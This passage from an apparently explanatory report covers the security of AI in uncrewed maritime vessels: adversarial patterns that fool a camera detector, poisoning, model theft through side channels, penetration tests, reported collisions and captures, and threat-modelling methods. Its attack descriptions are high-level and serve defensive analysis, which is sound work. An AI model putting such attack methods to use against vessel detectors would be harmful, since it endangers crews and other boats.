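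Without an attack, DFCR reduced the average error by 29% over 300 scenes, but the standard deviation of the errors rose from 0.17 to 0.24. Some real contacts probably received lower scores than before.

All the attacks in the table created false contacts, whereas the crash happened because the detector failed to report a real vessel. Walter and colleagues expect sensor fusion to help against poisoned models too, but they did not test poisoning. Radar would still show the hidden vessel, which supports their view. However, if the vessel has no AIS, an attacker who hides it from the camera would also leave its radar contact without a match, and the first check might then lower confidence in that contact.

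The checks also raised average processing time from 0.098 to 0.278 seconds on a powerful laptop processor with a separate graphics card. At that speed, a tracker that needs ten frames would take 2.8 seconds, well within the 9.3-second limit for the two craft approaching at a combined 40 knots. A small onboard computer would be slower, which Walter and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They also note that an attacker could overload the matching step with many contacts, but they did not test this.

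### Reaching the AI through the network

The pixel attacks are more plausible if an intruder is already in the onboard network. The group's fourth study, *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology* (Walter, Vineetha Harish and colleagues, 2025), deals with ordinary break-ins of this kind. The group carried out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system, on working AI systems, remote operations centres and autonomous vessels. They combined the results into one case study in which the consequences could be devastating.

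The case study combines the results of separate tests from the SAIMAS project on the systems that host the AI. It supports the claim that weaknesses in conventional systems can put the AI at risk, but because the tests were separate, it is weaker evidence of how easily one intruder could get all the way from an office computer to a moving vessel.

RED-AI had already listed known flaws in common AI development software that attackers might use to get in. One lets a model file run hidden code when someone opens it. Updates fix most of the flaws, and many would not affect the detector once it is aboard, so the list is mainly a warning about the developer's computers. Bauza also sends the detector's labels and scores to the operations centre. Anyone who intercepted and decoded them would learn how the model responds to different objects.

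The remote operations centre is itself an attractive target because a person there normally steers the vessel. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *SeXTANt (Secure X Trustworthy AI Navigation)*, UK law allows semi-autonomous ships but not fully autonomous ones. An intruder who can send steering commands from the centre has little need to fool a camera model.

A Finnish study, independent of the Plymouth group, raised similar concerns. *Security Challenges in Commercial off-the-shelf Equipment Integration for Small Autonomous Vessels* (Kalliovaara, 2025) analysed the design of eM/S Salama, a 6.8-metre electric catamaran, and its operations centre, but did not involve a break-in. The vessel has separate networks for navigation, remote operation and the sensors used for autonomy. Only the remote operation network can be reached from outside, through an encrypted connection over commercial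 mobile networks. A control unit on that network receives commands from shore, and other units turn them into signals for the motors and rudder. Kalliovaara identifies the receiving unit as the main point of attack and warns that an intruder could move from there to other systems.

International rules on cyber risk offer little protection to boats of Salama's size, because the requirement that Kalliovaara discusses covers only passenger ships on international voyages and commercial vessels over 500 gross tonnage.

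The U.S. Coast Guard reports that in its 2025 missions, its security teams got into maritime operators' systems 53% of the time with simple phishing, a deceptive message that tricks someone into giving access. The figure isn't specific to centres that control uncrewed vessels, where the rate may be quite different.

### Trials of collision-avoidance software

Trials of navigation software usually test whether a vessel makes safe decisions when nobody is attacking it. They can take place in a simulator, at sea, or combine the two.

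| Trial | Setting | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager AI in 55 traffic scenarios | Simulation | No scores |
| German Aerospace Center test | Real vessel, simulated traffic | Limitations of the tested system |
| Royal Navy demonstration, 2025 | At sea, steered from shore | No failure figures |
| Ocean trial supervised from Plymouth, 2026 | At sea | Claim of uninterrupted operation, no error rates |

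The largest simulation exercise tested Voyager AI, a navigation program from Robosys. The Dutch research institute MARIN ran it through 55 benchmark scenarios from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* describes head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more ships. Further tests covered dense traffic, fishing vessels and navigation near the shore. MARIN scored the program on safety, predictability and compliance with the international collision regulations (COLREG), but the article doesn't report the scores.

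The headline also claims more than the article, which says that the test bed will be able to validate such systems "once mature". Unmanned Systems Technology (2023) reports that MARIN began using an earlier version of the product, Voyager 100, as its benchmark in 2020, while it was still developing the test bed. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to publish them, along with scores for rival products.

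*Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2023) explains that automated ships must follow the same collision rules as conventional ones, and that a fixed, structured set of encounters lets testers check this systematically. Such a set is less useful for estimating an accident rate. Even if a program passed all 55 scenarios, and the scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, its failure rate could still be as high as 5.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Test designers also choose scenarios to cover different situations, not to match how often those situations occur at sea.

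A simulator may also give the navigation program the exact positions of other ships. This tests the choice of manoeuvre but not the camera model that has to find the ships first. Bauza's module would avoid every ship whose position it received and still hit the one carrying the pattern. Adding errors to the simulated positions, or leaving some ships out, would make the test harder and more informative.

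In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel of the German Aerospace Center put a real vessel among simulated ships. They tested the collision avoidance of an automatic track control system and exposed some of its limitations. The vessel responds to real wind and water but can't hit the simulated ships, so the method suits near-collisions, which are too dangerous to stage with two real ships. A real camera won't capture the simulated traffic, though, unless software adds it to the images.

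Sea trials include the camera, the weather and the radio link, but public accounts of them contain few measurements. In a 2025 demonstration, the Royal Navy steered one boat off Portsmouth and another in Wales from a base in North Devon (Royal Navy, 2025). The demonstration showed that remote steering works over those distances, but it provided little evidence about AI because people were piloting the boats.

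Unmanned Systems Technology's *USV Completes Multi-Domain Ocean Trial With Modular Payload Integration* (2026) describes a trial of a vessel controlled from a centre in Plymouth. The trial ran through temperatures above 35°C, waves over two metres high and electrical storms "without interrupting operations". This claim is about endurance and doesn't measure the accuracy of the vessel's AI, since a vessel can miss buoys and still keep operating.

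Research vessels may eventually provide better figures. Gezer (2025) notes that researchers have used two half-scale Norwegian ferries, milliAmpere1 and milliAmpere2, to develop and check sensor fusion, collision avoidance and docking in real harbours. Bauza was due to receive Voyager AI in the third quarter of 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Royal Navy awards contract for AI-powered unmanned vessel*. The Plymouth group could then attack a commercial navigation program at sea, but the group's earlier results for the dropout module might no longer apply to the vessel.

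### Gaps in the evidence

Misclassification is the only one of the four failures that these tests have clearly produced on a real vessel. There appears to be no published measurement of an attack at sea causing a missed deadline, a stolen model or disclosed data. Walter and colleagues came closest to testing a deadline by reporting processing times in the fusion study, but they did not compare them with the time available for a manoeuvre.

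RED-AI assessed model theft but did not attempt it. Walter and colleagues thought theft unlikely while Bauza was operating, because an attacker would find it hard to query the model aboard a moving vessel. They also say that the detector is easy to recreate and its training data are not sensitive. These are good reasons to give theft a low priority on Bauza, but they don't apply to a captured mine detector.

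Data disclosure has been reported outside these tests. TWZ's *Chinese Components In Royal Navy's New Drone Boat Raise Cyber Security Concerns* (2026) cites a newspaper report that cameras on Royal Navy uncrewed boats had sent data to a device in China. The boats' maker told Naval Technology that no sensitive information had left the intended channels. If data did leak, it did so through a component's internet connection, not through an attack on the AI.

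The four Plymouth studies also overlap too much to count as independent confirmations. Walter and Tam worked on all of them, the second and third used the same vessel and type of detector, and the group chose the attacks used to test its own defence. The researchers withheld the data behind RED-AI for security reasons, which is understandable for a Navy platform, but outsiders can't check how many runs preceded the crash. Another group could repeat the test with its own small craft and a printed pattern, and publish the number of attempts, the distances and the results without releasing anything about Bauza.

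## Reports of accidents, lost vessels and captured vessels

Uncrewed vessels have collided with other boats, drifted onto foreign coasts and been captured by rival forces in incidents that no researcher staged. There appears to be no public case in which an investigator traced such an incident to a wrong or late answer from an AI model, or in which an owner confirmed that a captor copied a model. Most of the reports contain too little detail to show whether either happened.

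### Two accidents in California

During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another uncrewed boat hit its starboard side, rode over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it the following month in an article also published by TRT World. Based on the footage, The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reported that the stalled boat appeared to be a Corsair, built by Saronic, and that the other was a GARC, a fast combat craft built by BlackSea Technologies.

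A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. Reuters' sources said this vessel also came from BlackSea, but the Navy would not confirm the model.

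The best available explanation comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the accidents, who told Reuters that both resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment.

Much of the code that can cause a "software failure" has nothing to do with a trained model. The moving boat could have hit the stalled one for any of the reasons in the table, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

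| Possible explanation | Type of failure |
|---|---|
| The detector never reported the stalled boat | Misclassification |
| The detector reported it too late for the boat to turn | Missed deadline |
| The detector reported it in time, but the message reached the steering too late | Missed deadline, although the model itself was fast enough |
| The message never reached the steering | Communication fault |
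| Someone had switched off collision avoidance or was steering by hand | Human error |

The source's remark about communication fits the third and fourth explanations best, but it could equally refer to the boat that stalled. That boat may have stopped on purpose, as a fallback after losing contact.

An investigator would need logs from the detector and the steering system, with synchronised clocks, to choose between these explanations. If the moving boat was travelling at 30 knots, it covered about 15 metres a second, so a two-second error between the logs could make a timely detection look 30 metres too late. Nobody has published such logs or said whether the boat's collision avoidance used a trained model. The evidence for an AI failure is weak, while the evidence for a software problem is reasonable but depends heavily on one person.

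The June accident looks even less like an AI failure. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that, according to a preliminary investigation, the vessel had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not respond when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. The Maritime Executive writes that a human participant sent it, which goes further than the Navy's statement. Both accounts attribute the engine start to a mistaken command, and neither mentions an error in how a model interpreted the vessel's surroundings.

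After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels, two people told Reuters. The Pentagon did not explain the pause. The Reuters article doesn't say how much of the contract money the Pentagon had already spent, and it gives no repair costs.

### How an accident becomes an "AI incident"

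Public databases have nevertheless classified these accidents as AI incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* covers the capsizing but states only that the vessel reportedly received an inadvertent command. *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in the OECD's online incident monitor, attributes both accidents to "AI-related malfunctions". An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view.

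The monitor classifies accidents involving these boats as AI incidents because the boats navigate and make decisions autonomously. This rule is defensible for deciding what to include in a database, since a narrower one would exclude cases whose cause emerges only later. But it is a poor way to decide what caused an accident, because it would also make a flat battery on an autonomous boat an AI malfunction. Anyone who used such entries to estimate how often maritime AI fails would count two failures in California, although the evidence doesn't establish that AI failed in either case.

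### The Lake Erie collision

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated one collision in much more detail. On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat travelling at about 20 knots hit a research vessel on Lake Erie, about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The research vessel, a SeaTrac SP-48 less than five metres long, belonged to a laboratory of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

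The SP-48 was in a mode that kept it near a chosen position. If it drifted more than 150 feet away, it automatically returned to preset waypoints, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026). Its pilot was monitoring it from home. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the vessel's navigational cameras and video recording were off.

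The person steering the recreational boat had six decades of experience but little chance of seeing the SP-48, which rose only about a foot above the water in three-foot waves. AIS would have shown the SP-48's position, but the recreational boat had its AIS, radar and chart plotter switched off, which is legal for a boat of that size. Radar might not have helped anyway, because the SP-48's fibreglass hull reflects little of the signal. The pilot ashore probably had no way of seeing the collision coming either, because the SP-48's cameras were off and the recreational boat was sending no AIS signal.

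The collision destroyed the SP-48, worth an estimated $186,000, and caused about $100,000 of damage to the recreational boat, for a total of about $286,000 before any legal or investigation costs. These are the clearest figures for financial loss among the accidents here. The person steering had minor injuries.

The NTSB attributed this collision to the automated vessel's poor visibility, and found that NOAA had monitored the vessel too little and had not adequately assessed the risk from local traffic. The attribution is strong because the NTSB is independent, investigated both vessels and published its conclusions. The collision fits neither misclassification nor a missed deadline, because no camera model was being used to detect traffic. The automatic positioning seems to have worked.

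An AI lookout might have prevented the collision, but only if someone had switched on the cameras and the SP-48 could have moved away or warned the other boat. Two days after the collision, the Coast Guard was asking for details of the SP-48's lighting and collision avoidance system (NOAA, 2024). The NTSB issued its six recommendations more than two years later, on 27 October 2026, including a more visible design, monitoring suited to the vessel's actual level of autonomy, and national standards for visibility and collision avoidance. The NTSB found that no industry-wide standards on these matters covered uncrewed surface vessels in US inland and territorial waters at the time of the collision.

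### Jamming and false satellite positions

In June 2026, a Ukrainian naval drone ended up off the Romanian coast. The Ukrainian Navy said that Russian electronic warfare had made the drone lose control (Butun, 2026, *Ukraine claims drone ended up near Romanian coast after Russian jamming*). Romanian media reported that a drone, identified by military sources as a Magura V5, exploded in the port of Constanta while officials were inspecting it. Russia denied responsibility.

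Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, so a vessel may lose its operator's commands, its satellite position or both. If Ukraine's account is right, jamming caused the drone to lose control, possibly without any mistake by an AI model. Reuters describes Ukraine's sea drones as primarily remote-controlled. A drone that could navigate by camera might have continued safely or stopped, as Bauza's dropout module is meant to do, but the reports don't mention what fallback this one had. The claim of jamming comes from one side in a war, without published evidence.

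Spoofing is harder to notice because it replaces the true satellite signal with a false one that the receiver accepts. Suppose a vessel is following a planned route 500 metres east of a shoal, and a false signal places it 1,200 metres further east. The steering software turns west to correct the apparent error, and the vessel hits the shoal. Retraining the model would not help, because the software worked as designed and its calculation was right for the position it received.

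Unlike most adversarial examples, a false position would also mislead a human navigator who relied on it. The remedy is to compare the satellite position with something independent, such as a radar image of the coast or the distance travelled since the last reliable position.

On 10 May 2025, the crewed container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. Windward, a company that analyses ship movements, studied the ship's AIS track and attributed the grounding to GPS interference. This is fairly good evidence that bad position data can put a large ship aground even without AI, although a company's analysis is not an official investigation. If the same thing happened to a ship with an AI navigator, it would be misleading to count the grounding as misclassification just because an AI was navigating.

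### Vessels in other hands

A vessel that stops working or loses its link can also expose its owner's secrets, because whoever finds it gains physical access to the device. The table lists captures that the United States has acknowledged.

| Date | Vessel | What happened | What the US said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Underwater glider | China took it in the South China Sea and returned it five days later | Unclassified; measured temperature, salinity and the speed of sound |
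| August 2022 | Saildrone Explorer | An Iranian ship towed it in the Gulf, then released it | Commercial technology, not sensitive |
| Days later, 2022 | Two Saildrone Explorers | An Iranian frigate lifted them from the Red Sea and returned them the next day | Commercial technology, not sensitive |
| September 2026 | Dive-LD underwater vessel | It malfunctioned, and Iran captured it near the Strait of Hormuz | Older model, no sensitive data, no classified sonar or radar |

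The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes the three Iranian cases. The Associated Press's *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (2026) gives the US description of Saildrone technology, which reflects the military's long-standing position on these craft.

The glider is a poor example of AI theft. It was valuable mainly for its measurements, which help navies predict how sound travels underwater, and nothing in the US description suggests it carried a trained model. The Saildrones, which the US uses to watch shipping, are better candidates, but the US has not disclosed which models or recordings were aboard in 2022.

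A captor may copy a vessel's data even if it returns the vessel quickly. At 100 megabytes a second, it could copy a terabyte of unencrypted recordings in under three hours and a 10-megabyte detector in a tenth of a second. One night would be enough for both, whereas extracting even a few layers of weights from a chip's emissions took days in the laboratory. The two Saildrones reportedly came back without their cameras, so somebody probably had time to remove equipment, but that doesn't show whether anyone copied the storage.

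Iran is not known to have returned the Dive-LD, and it and the United States describe the vessel very differently. According to The Korea Times' *Iran Guards say seized unmanned US submarine drone in Hormuz* (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guards called it one of the most modern US underwater drones and said that the US fleet had received it in 2025. US Central Command called it an older model. Both statements could be true, since a navy can take delivery of an older design. Iran also has an obvious motive to make its prize sound valuable, as the United States does to make the loss sound small.

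Iranian media said that the vessel could map the seabed, look for mines and inspect cables and pipelines. Central Command said that the vessel was surveying regional waters when it malfunctioned, but had not collected sensitive data. Survey vessels normally record what they survey, so this one probably held some data that Central Command judged not to be sensitive. Even ordinary seabed images could show Iran where US forces had been looking.

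The US statement mentions data, sonar and radar but not software, so it doesn't establish whether the Dive-LD carried a trained model or whether its storage was encrypted. Iran released close-up footage of the sensors, body panels and fasteners, which shows that it had the vessel but not that it had read any data stored inside. Iran's possession of the vessel created an opportunity for IP theft and data disclosure, but there is no public evidence that either occurred. The cause of the malfunction is unknown.

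### Disputed captures and stray drones

Even the number of captures is uncertain. *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett, 2026) reports that later in September, a US official denied that an Iranian video showed a burning American Saildrone. The following week, Central Command said that US forces had stopped small Iranian boats from taking a Saildrone and that all its surface drones were accounted for. The US military said it had destroyed two boats. Iranian state media said that two fishing boats had come under attack and that several fishermen were missing, according to Associated Press.

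The Revolutionary Guards' navy also says it seized an uncrewed US vessel overnight in the Strait of Hormuz. Yeni Şafak's *Iran claims it seized unmanned US vessel in Strait of Hormuz* cites only the Iranian statement and doesn't describe the vessel or its contents, so this may or may not be the disputed Saildrone. Iran has therefore claimed two or three captures during the war, and the United States has confirmed one.

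Foreign authorities sometimes obtain vessels they did not set out to capture. In May 2026, fishermen found a sea drone in a cave near the Greek island of Lefkada, and the coastguard towed it to port. Polsat News' *Tajemniczy dron setki kilometrów od Ukrainy. Znalezisko u wybrzeży kraju NATO* (2026) cites Greek reports that the drone carried explosives, resembled a Magura V5 and still had its engine running. It had no visible markings. Greek experts were to examine whether a technical fault or a lost link had brought it there.

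Turkish officials made a similar find in July 2025, a three-metre drone that looked a bit like a jet ski and reportedly carried explosives, according to The Maritime Executive's *Turkish Fishermen Find Unexploded Drone in Waters Near Istanbul* (2026). None of these reports mentions a trained model aboard. If the craft were mainly remote-controlled, their radios and encryption keys may have been worth more than any AI. The explosion in Constanta also shows that examining an armed drone is dangerous, and that danger gives its owner some unintended protection against theft.

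The closest reported case of data disclosure, the disputed transfer of camera data from Royal Navy boats to China, involved no capture at all.

### Missing hours and silent owners

Nobody publishes the total hours uncrewed vessels spend at sea, so readers can't calculate an accident rate from the reports. Two accidents in 500 hours would be alarming, but two in 100,000 hours might compare well with crewed boats. BlackSea has delivered more than 100 GARCs, according to The Maritime Executive, but that number doesn't show how long the boats have operated or how much of that time a person was steering.

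The US shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls Industries says its autonomy software has operated for 12,000 hours at sea on more than 30 platforms, according to Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW*. The article doesn't give the number of accidents or near misses. Even if there were no accidents, the true rate could still be as high as one per 4,000 hours at the usual 95% confidence level, or about two a year for a vessel constantly at sea. Hours in a cleared test area are also weaker evidence than hours among fishing boats and ferries.

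Some accidents are more likely to become public than others. The July collision in California was unreported until Reuters obtained the videos, while the Lake Erie case was hard to keep quiet because it involved a private boat. A navy that loses a vessel in its own test area may have good security reasons to say nothing, and a company negotiating its next contract has commercial reasons. Near misses are probably far more common than collisions, so they could provide the most evidence about late or wrong detections, but they are the least likely to become public.

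The lack of public reports is much weaker evidence that no thefts have happened than that no serious collisions have. If ten uncrewed vessels had hit civilian boats and each collision had an 80% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about one in ten million. If thieves had copied ten models and each theft had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be about 90%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between them is realistic, because a collision leaves wreckage and witnesses, whereas a rival can buy a vessel and copy its memory in a workshop without the seller finding out.

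## Threat models that use the four failures

Owners of uncrewed vessels have no public accident or theft rates, so they have to judge which failures to guard against first. A threat model makes that judgement easier to check because it sets out what the owner wants to protect, who might attack it and how, what the consequences would be, and what the owner could do about it.

### From assets to countermeasures

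An analyst working on the cable-inspection vessel would begin by listing its assets. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 for a typical company system, and the trained model file is only one of them. The list for the cable vessel might be the vessel, the camera, the model, the survey images, the mission plan and the computer the developer uses to retrain the model. The analyst could easily overlook that computer because it stays ashore.

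The analyst then lists the attackers and what each can reach. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) recommends considering attackers' motives, goals, skills and equipment. A rival company might want the model and can buy a vessel of the same type. A saboteur might want damage to the cable to go unreported and can put objects on the seabed. A disgruntled employee may be able to change the training data. The analyst should also list causes other than attackers, such as silt, heat and ordinary mistakes.

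Next, the analyst considers each of the four failures for each attacker. Many combinations are too unlikely to pursue. For example, someone who can only put objects on the seabed has almost no chance of copying the model. The analyst works out the consequences of the remaining combinations and rates how likely and how serious each one is. In one such case, the model might label a torn stretch of armour as intact, and the cable might later fail because of the damage.

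The last step is to choose countermeasures. Breier and colleagues point out that an owner can also avoid, transfer or accept a risk. For example, the cable vessel's owner could turn down surveys off a hostile coast, insure the vessel, and accept that it will sometimes follow a rope and have to repeat a survey. The analyst should then rate all the risks again, because a countermeasure against one failure may have made another more likely.

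### How other schemes divide the same ground

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for software, has six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining access rights one shouldn't have). *Systematic Cyber Threat Modeling for Maritime Operations* (2025) explains that the analyst draws a diagram of how data flow through the system, then looks for threats to each part.

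The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its main groups for models like the cable detector are evasion (altering inputs), poisoning and privacy attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the US research organisation MITRE, lists known attack techniques by stage, from reconnaissance to final impact.

| Scheme | Misclassification | Missed deadline | IP theft | Data disclosure |
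|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Tampering or spoofing | Denial of service | Information disclosure | Information disclosure |
| NIST | Evasion, poisoning | Attacks on availability | Privacy attacks | Privacy attacks |
| MITRE ATLAS | Mainly the impact stage | Mainly the impact stage | Mainly the exfiltration stage | Mainly the exfiltration stage |
| Bitton and colleagues | Evasion, model corruption, wrong-prediction flooding | Model denial of service | Model extraction | Membership inference, property inference, data reconstruction |
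| PICTURE | Integrity | Availability | Confidentiality | Confidentiality |

STRIDE fits poorly when the attacker changes only the physical scene. A saboteur who lays a patterned rope across the cable has not altered any data in the computer or impersonated anyone. Bolbot, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity risk assessment of a marine Dual-Fuel engine on inland waterways ship*, respond to a similar criticism, that STRIDE misses false signals, by saying these fit under tampering. That works for classifying a threat someone has already thought of, but an analyst who looks for tampering in files and network traffic may never think of the rope.

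Two analysts can reasonably categorize the same attack differently. Bitton and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detection system that raises so many false alarms that it becomes useless. They count this wrong-prediction flooding as an attack on availability, because the operators lose the use of the system. Under the four failures, it is misclassification rather than a missed deadline, because each alarm is wrong and a faster chip would not correct it.

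All three of their data disclosure categories concern training data. None covers recovering the image a model is currently processing, which is a serious omission for a vessel whose images show where a cable is damaged.

PICTURE takes the broadest view of how attacks combine. According to ANR, the project treats adversarial examples, poisoning, model extraction and membership inference as part of the same attack surface as side channels and fault injection. This suits embedded AI, where stealing a model through a side channel can help an attacker craft an adversarial example. Breier and colleagues list hardware attacks separately and say that these attacks require physical access. But the experiments with Rowhammer and with an attacker's circuit on a shared chip show that access to the same chip or machine can be enough.

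The four failures are less detailed than any of these schemes except PICTURE's three properties, but they include accidents and distinguish the owner of the model from the owner of the data. A vessel's operator can also understand them without security training.

### Gaps in the four categories

Several problems fit none of the four categories, or fit only as the cause of one.

| Left out | Example on the cable vessel | Where the analyst can put it |
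|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | An employee changes labels, and the model later misses torn armour | Under misclassification, as a cause |
| Loss of evidence | The vessel sinks with its logs, so nobody can tell silt from sabotage | STRIDE's repudiation, or proof in the ANSSI course |
| Correct output from a false input | A false position leads the vessel away from its route | A separate entry for the position signal |
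| Takeover of the vessel | An intruder sends steering commands while the AI works normally | STRIDE's elevation of privilege |
| Energy drain | Every answer is correct and on time, but the battery runs out | Availability, with a limit on energy use |
| Human error after a correct output | A reviewer dismisses a correct damage warning | A separate entry for the operator's task |

Poisoning should have its own entry among the causes of misclassification because it requires a different remedy. Better cameras and slower speeds reduce errors caused by silt, whereas preventing poisoning requires control over who can change the training data. If poisoning were listed as a fifth failure, the analyst would count the same missed damage twice.

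Loss of evidence also harms later analyses. If the owner can't tell whether silt or a saboteur caused the system to miss damage last year, this year's ratings for both causes will be guesses.

### Starting from an attack or from a malfunction

STRIDE and ATLAS start from what an attacker might do, whereas safety engineers usually start from what might go wrong, whatever the cause. They have three common methods for this.

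In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes one component at a time and asks how it could fail and how that would affect the vessel. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "reverse" and "late" to each part of a process. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines control actions. For a stop command, for example, the team considers what happens if it never comes, comes when it isn't needed, comes at the wrong time or ends too soon. STPA can therefore find accidents in which every component works as designed but the components interact badly.

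These methods are good at finding misclassification and missed deadlines. Suppose a HAZOP team applies guidewords to the step "the model reports an obstacle". "No" means the model misses the obstacle, "other than" means it gives the wrong label, and "late" means it misses the deadline. Theft is harder to find because the step still goes as planned. The guideword "as well as", which stands for an additional activity, might lead the team to consider that someone could also be copying the model, but a team thinking about collisions could easily overlook this.

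Attack-led methods have the opposite gap, because catalogues of attack techniques don't include natural causes of failure such as silt. The catalogues are also long. Bolbot and colleagues note that MITRE ATT&CK, the knowledge base for ordinary cyberattacks on which ATLAS is modelled, has more than 600 techniques, and they consider it too much for their case.

A joint method called failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) adds STRIDE's threats and the weaknesses they exploit to an FMEA. The case study was a 300-kilowatt ship engine that runs on diesel and natural gas. Its electronic controller shuts the engine down when it receives abnormal readings. An attacker could therefore trigger this shutdown in a healthy engine by falsifying a reading. A joint table shows that a faulty sensor, which FMEA would list, and tampering, which STRIDE would list, both lead to the same loss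 of propulsion.

A row of such a table for the cable vessel might look like this:

| Component | Failure | Accidental cause | Attack and weakness | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and detector | An obstacle is missing from the output | Silt hides it | Someone alters images on an unprotected camera cable | The vessel hits the obstacle |

The table helps in choosing countermeasures. Authenticating the images stops only the attack, while a simple sonar that halts the vessel in front of any solid object works against both causes. FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, but an attacker may alter the images and disable the sonar at once.

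### Published maritime analyses

Most published analyses of cyber threats at sea deal with the ship's computers and communications, and the trained model barely appears in them.

In 2024, Nies, Wolsing and Bauer's *Threat Analysis for Novel Underwater Vehicles* examined the design of MUM, a German underwater vehicle tens of metres long. They profiled its likely attackers, collected threats, ranked them by effort and impact, and reviewed which components needed the most protection. Customers can attach their own mission modules to MUM, and these share an internal network with the guidance system, so an attacker who compromised a sonar module could reach the steering.

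Nies and colleagues selected eight top-priority threats. The most relevant were attacks on communications and on external sensors, malware in the guidance system, and malicious devices in the vehicle's basic modules. Their ranking covers competitors, employees, criminals, activists and people who cause damage by accident. It leaves out states, although they say that including them would reinforce the result. They list the vehicle's software, mission data and know-how as assets but do not mention a trained model, so the analysis does not obviously cover a detector that works normally but fails to recognise an obstacle.

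*Systematic Cyber Threat Modeling for Maritime Operations* covers conventional modern ships. The researchers built attack trees from earlier studies and interviews with ten experts, among them captains, technical consultants and security officers. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and branches into ways of reaching it. If an attack needs two independent steps with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it succeeds with probability $p_1p_2$. If either step is enough, the probability is

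$$P=1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

With probabilities of 10% and 20%, the first case gives 2% and the second 28%, so drawing the branches incorrectly can greatly change the result.

The study has 20 scenarios in which an attacker tries to crash, capsize or immobilise a ship. The experts found crashing and immobilising the most plausible and capsizing unlikely because ships are robustly designed. These goals match mission failure and collateral damage in the lecture's scheme. None of the goals is theft, and the ship systems the study describes, such as electronic charts, engines and autopilots, do not include a trained model.

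Louzis, in *Identifying Risks for Waterborne Digital Systems*, presents a HAZOP from WARRaNT, an EU-funded project. It examines how control of barges on the Rhine and around Antwerp passes between the ship and the remote operations centre. The team applied guidewords to each step of the procedure. For example, the steering and propulsion controls must be in neutral before the handover, and the safeguard is to check that they are. This is useful for embedded AI because a handover is a common fallback, and one that comes too late won't help. But the HAZOP covers steps that people carry out, and the paper mentions AI only as something such systems may contain.

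Erbas's (2024) master's thesis, *Application of PASTA Threat Modeling to ECDIS in Autonomous Ships*, comes closest to treating AI as an asset. PASTA links simulated attacks to the risks they create. The thesis applies it to the electronic chart system (ECDIS) and the algorithms that decide how an autonomous ship moves, and traces how attacks on them could make the ship break the collision regulations. One diagram shows the path of an adversarial attack.

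| Analysis | Method | Ranking | AI as an asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nies and colleagues | Five steps, combining several methods | Communications, sensors, guidance malware and malicious devices first | Not named |
| *Systematic Cyber Threat Modeling for Maritime Operations* | Attack trees, ten interviews | Crashing and immobilising most plausible | Not among the systems described |
| Louzis | HAZOP of a handover | Indicative results only | Mentioned, not analysed |
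| Erbas | PASTA | Attack paths to breaches of the collision rules | Yes, as decision algorithms |

### The cable vessel by failure and access

An analyst can combine the four failures with the four kinds of attacker access in one grid. Here the cable vessel works offshore from a support ship.

| Failure | Scene | Network | Same chip | Device itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | A patterned object on the seabed confuses the detector | An intruder replaces the model during an update | A hostile program flips bits in the weights | Someone replaces the model or tampers with the camera |
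| Missed deadline | Many cable-like objects create extra work | Heavy traffic delays the images | Another program uses up the processor's time | Damaged cooling slows the chip |
| IP theft | Almost impossible | An intruder copies the model from the support ship | A program or circuit measures the chip's activity | A thief reads the memory |
| Data disclosure | Little to gain, since the attacker can already see the cable | An intruder copies downloaded images | A circuit recovers images from changes in voltage | A thief reads the stored images |

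The risks in the grid change during a mission. A submerged vessel has hardly any link through which an intruder could reach it, so most of the risk in the network column arises on deck or in port, when the crew loads updates and downloads images. An attacker on the seabed can do nothing until the vessel dives.

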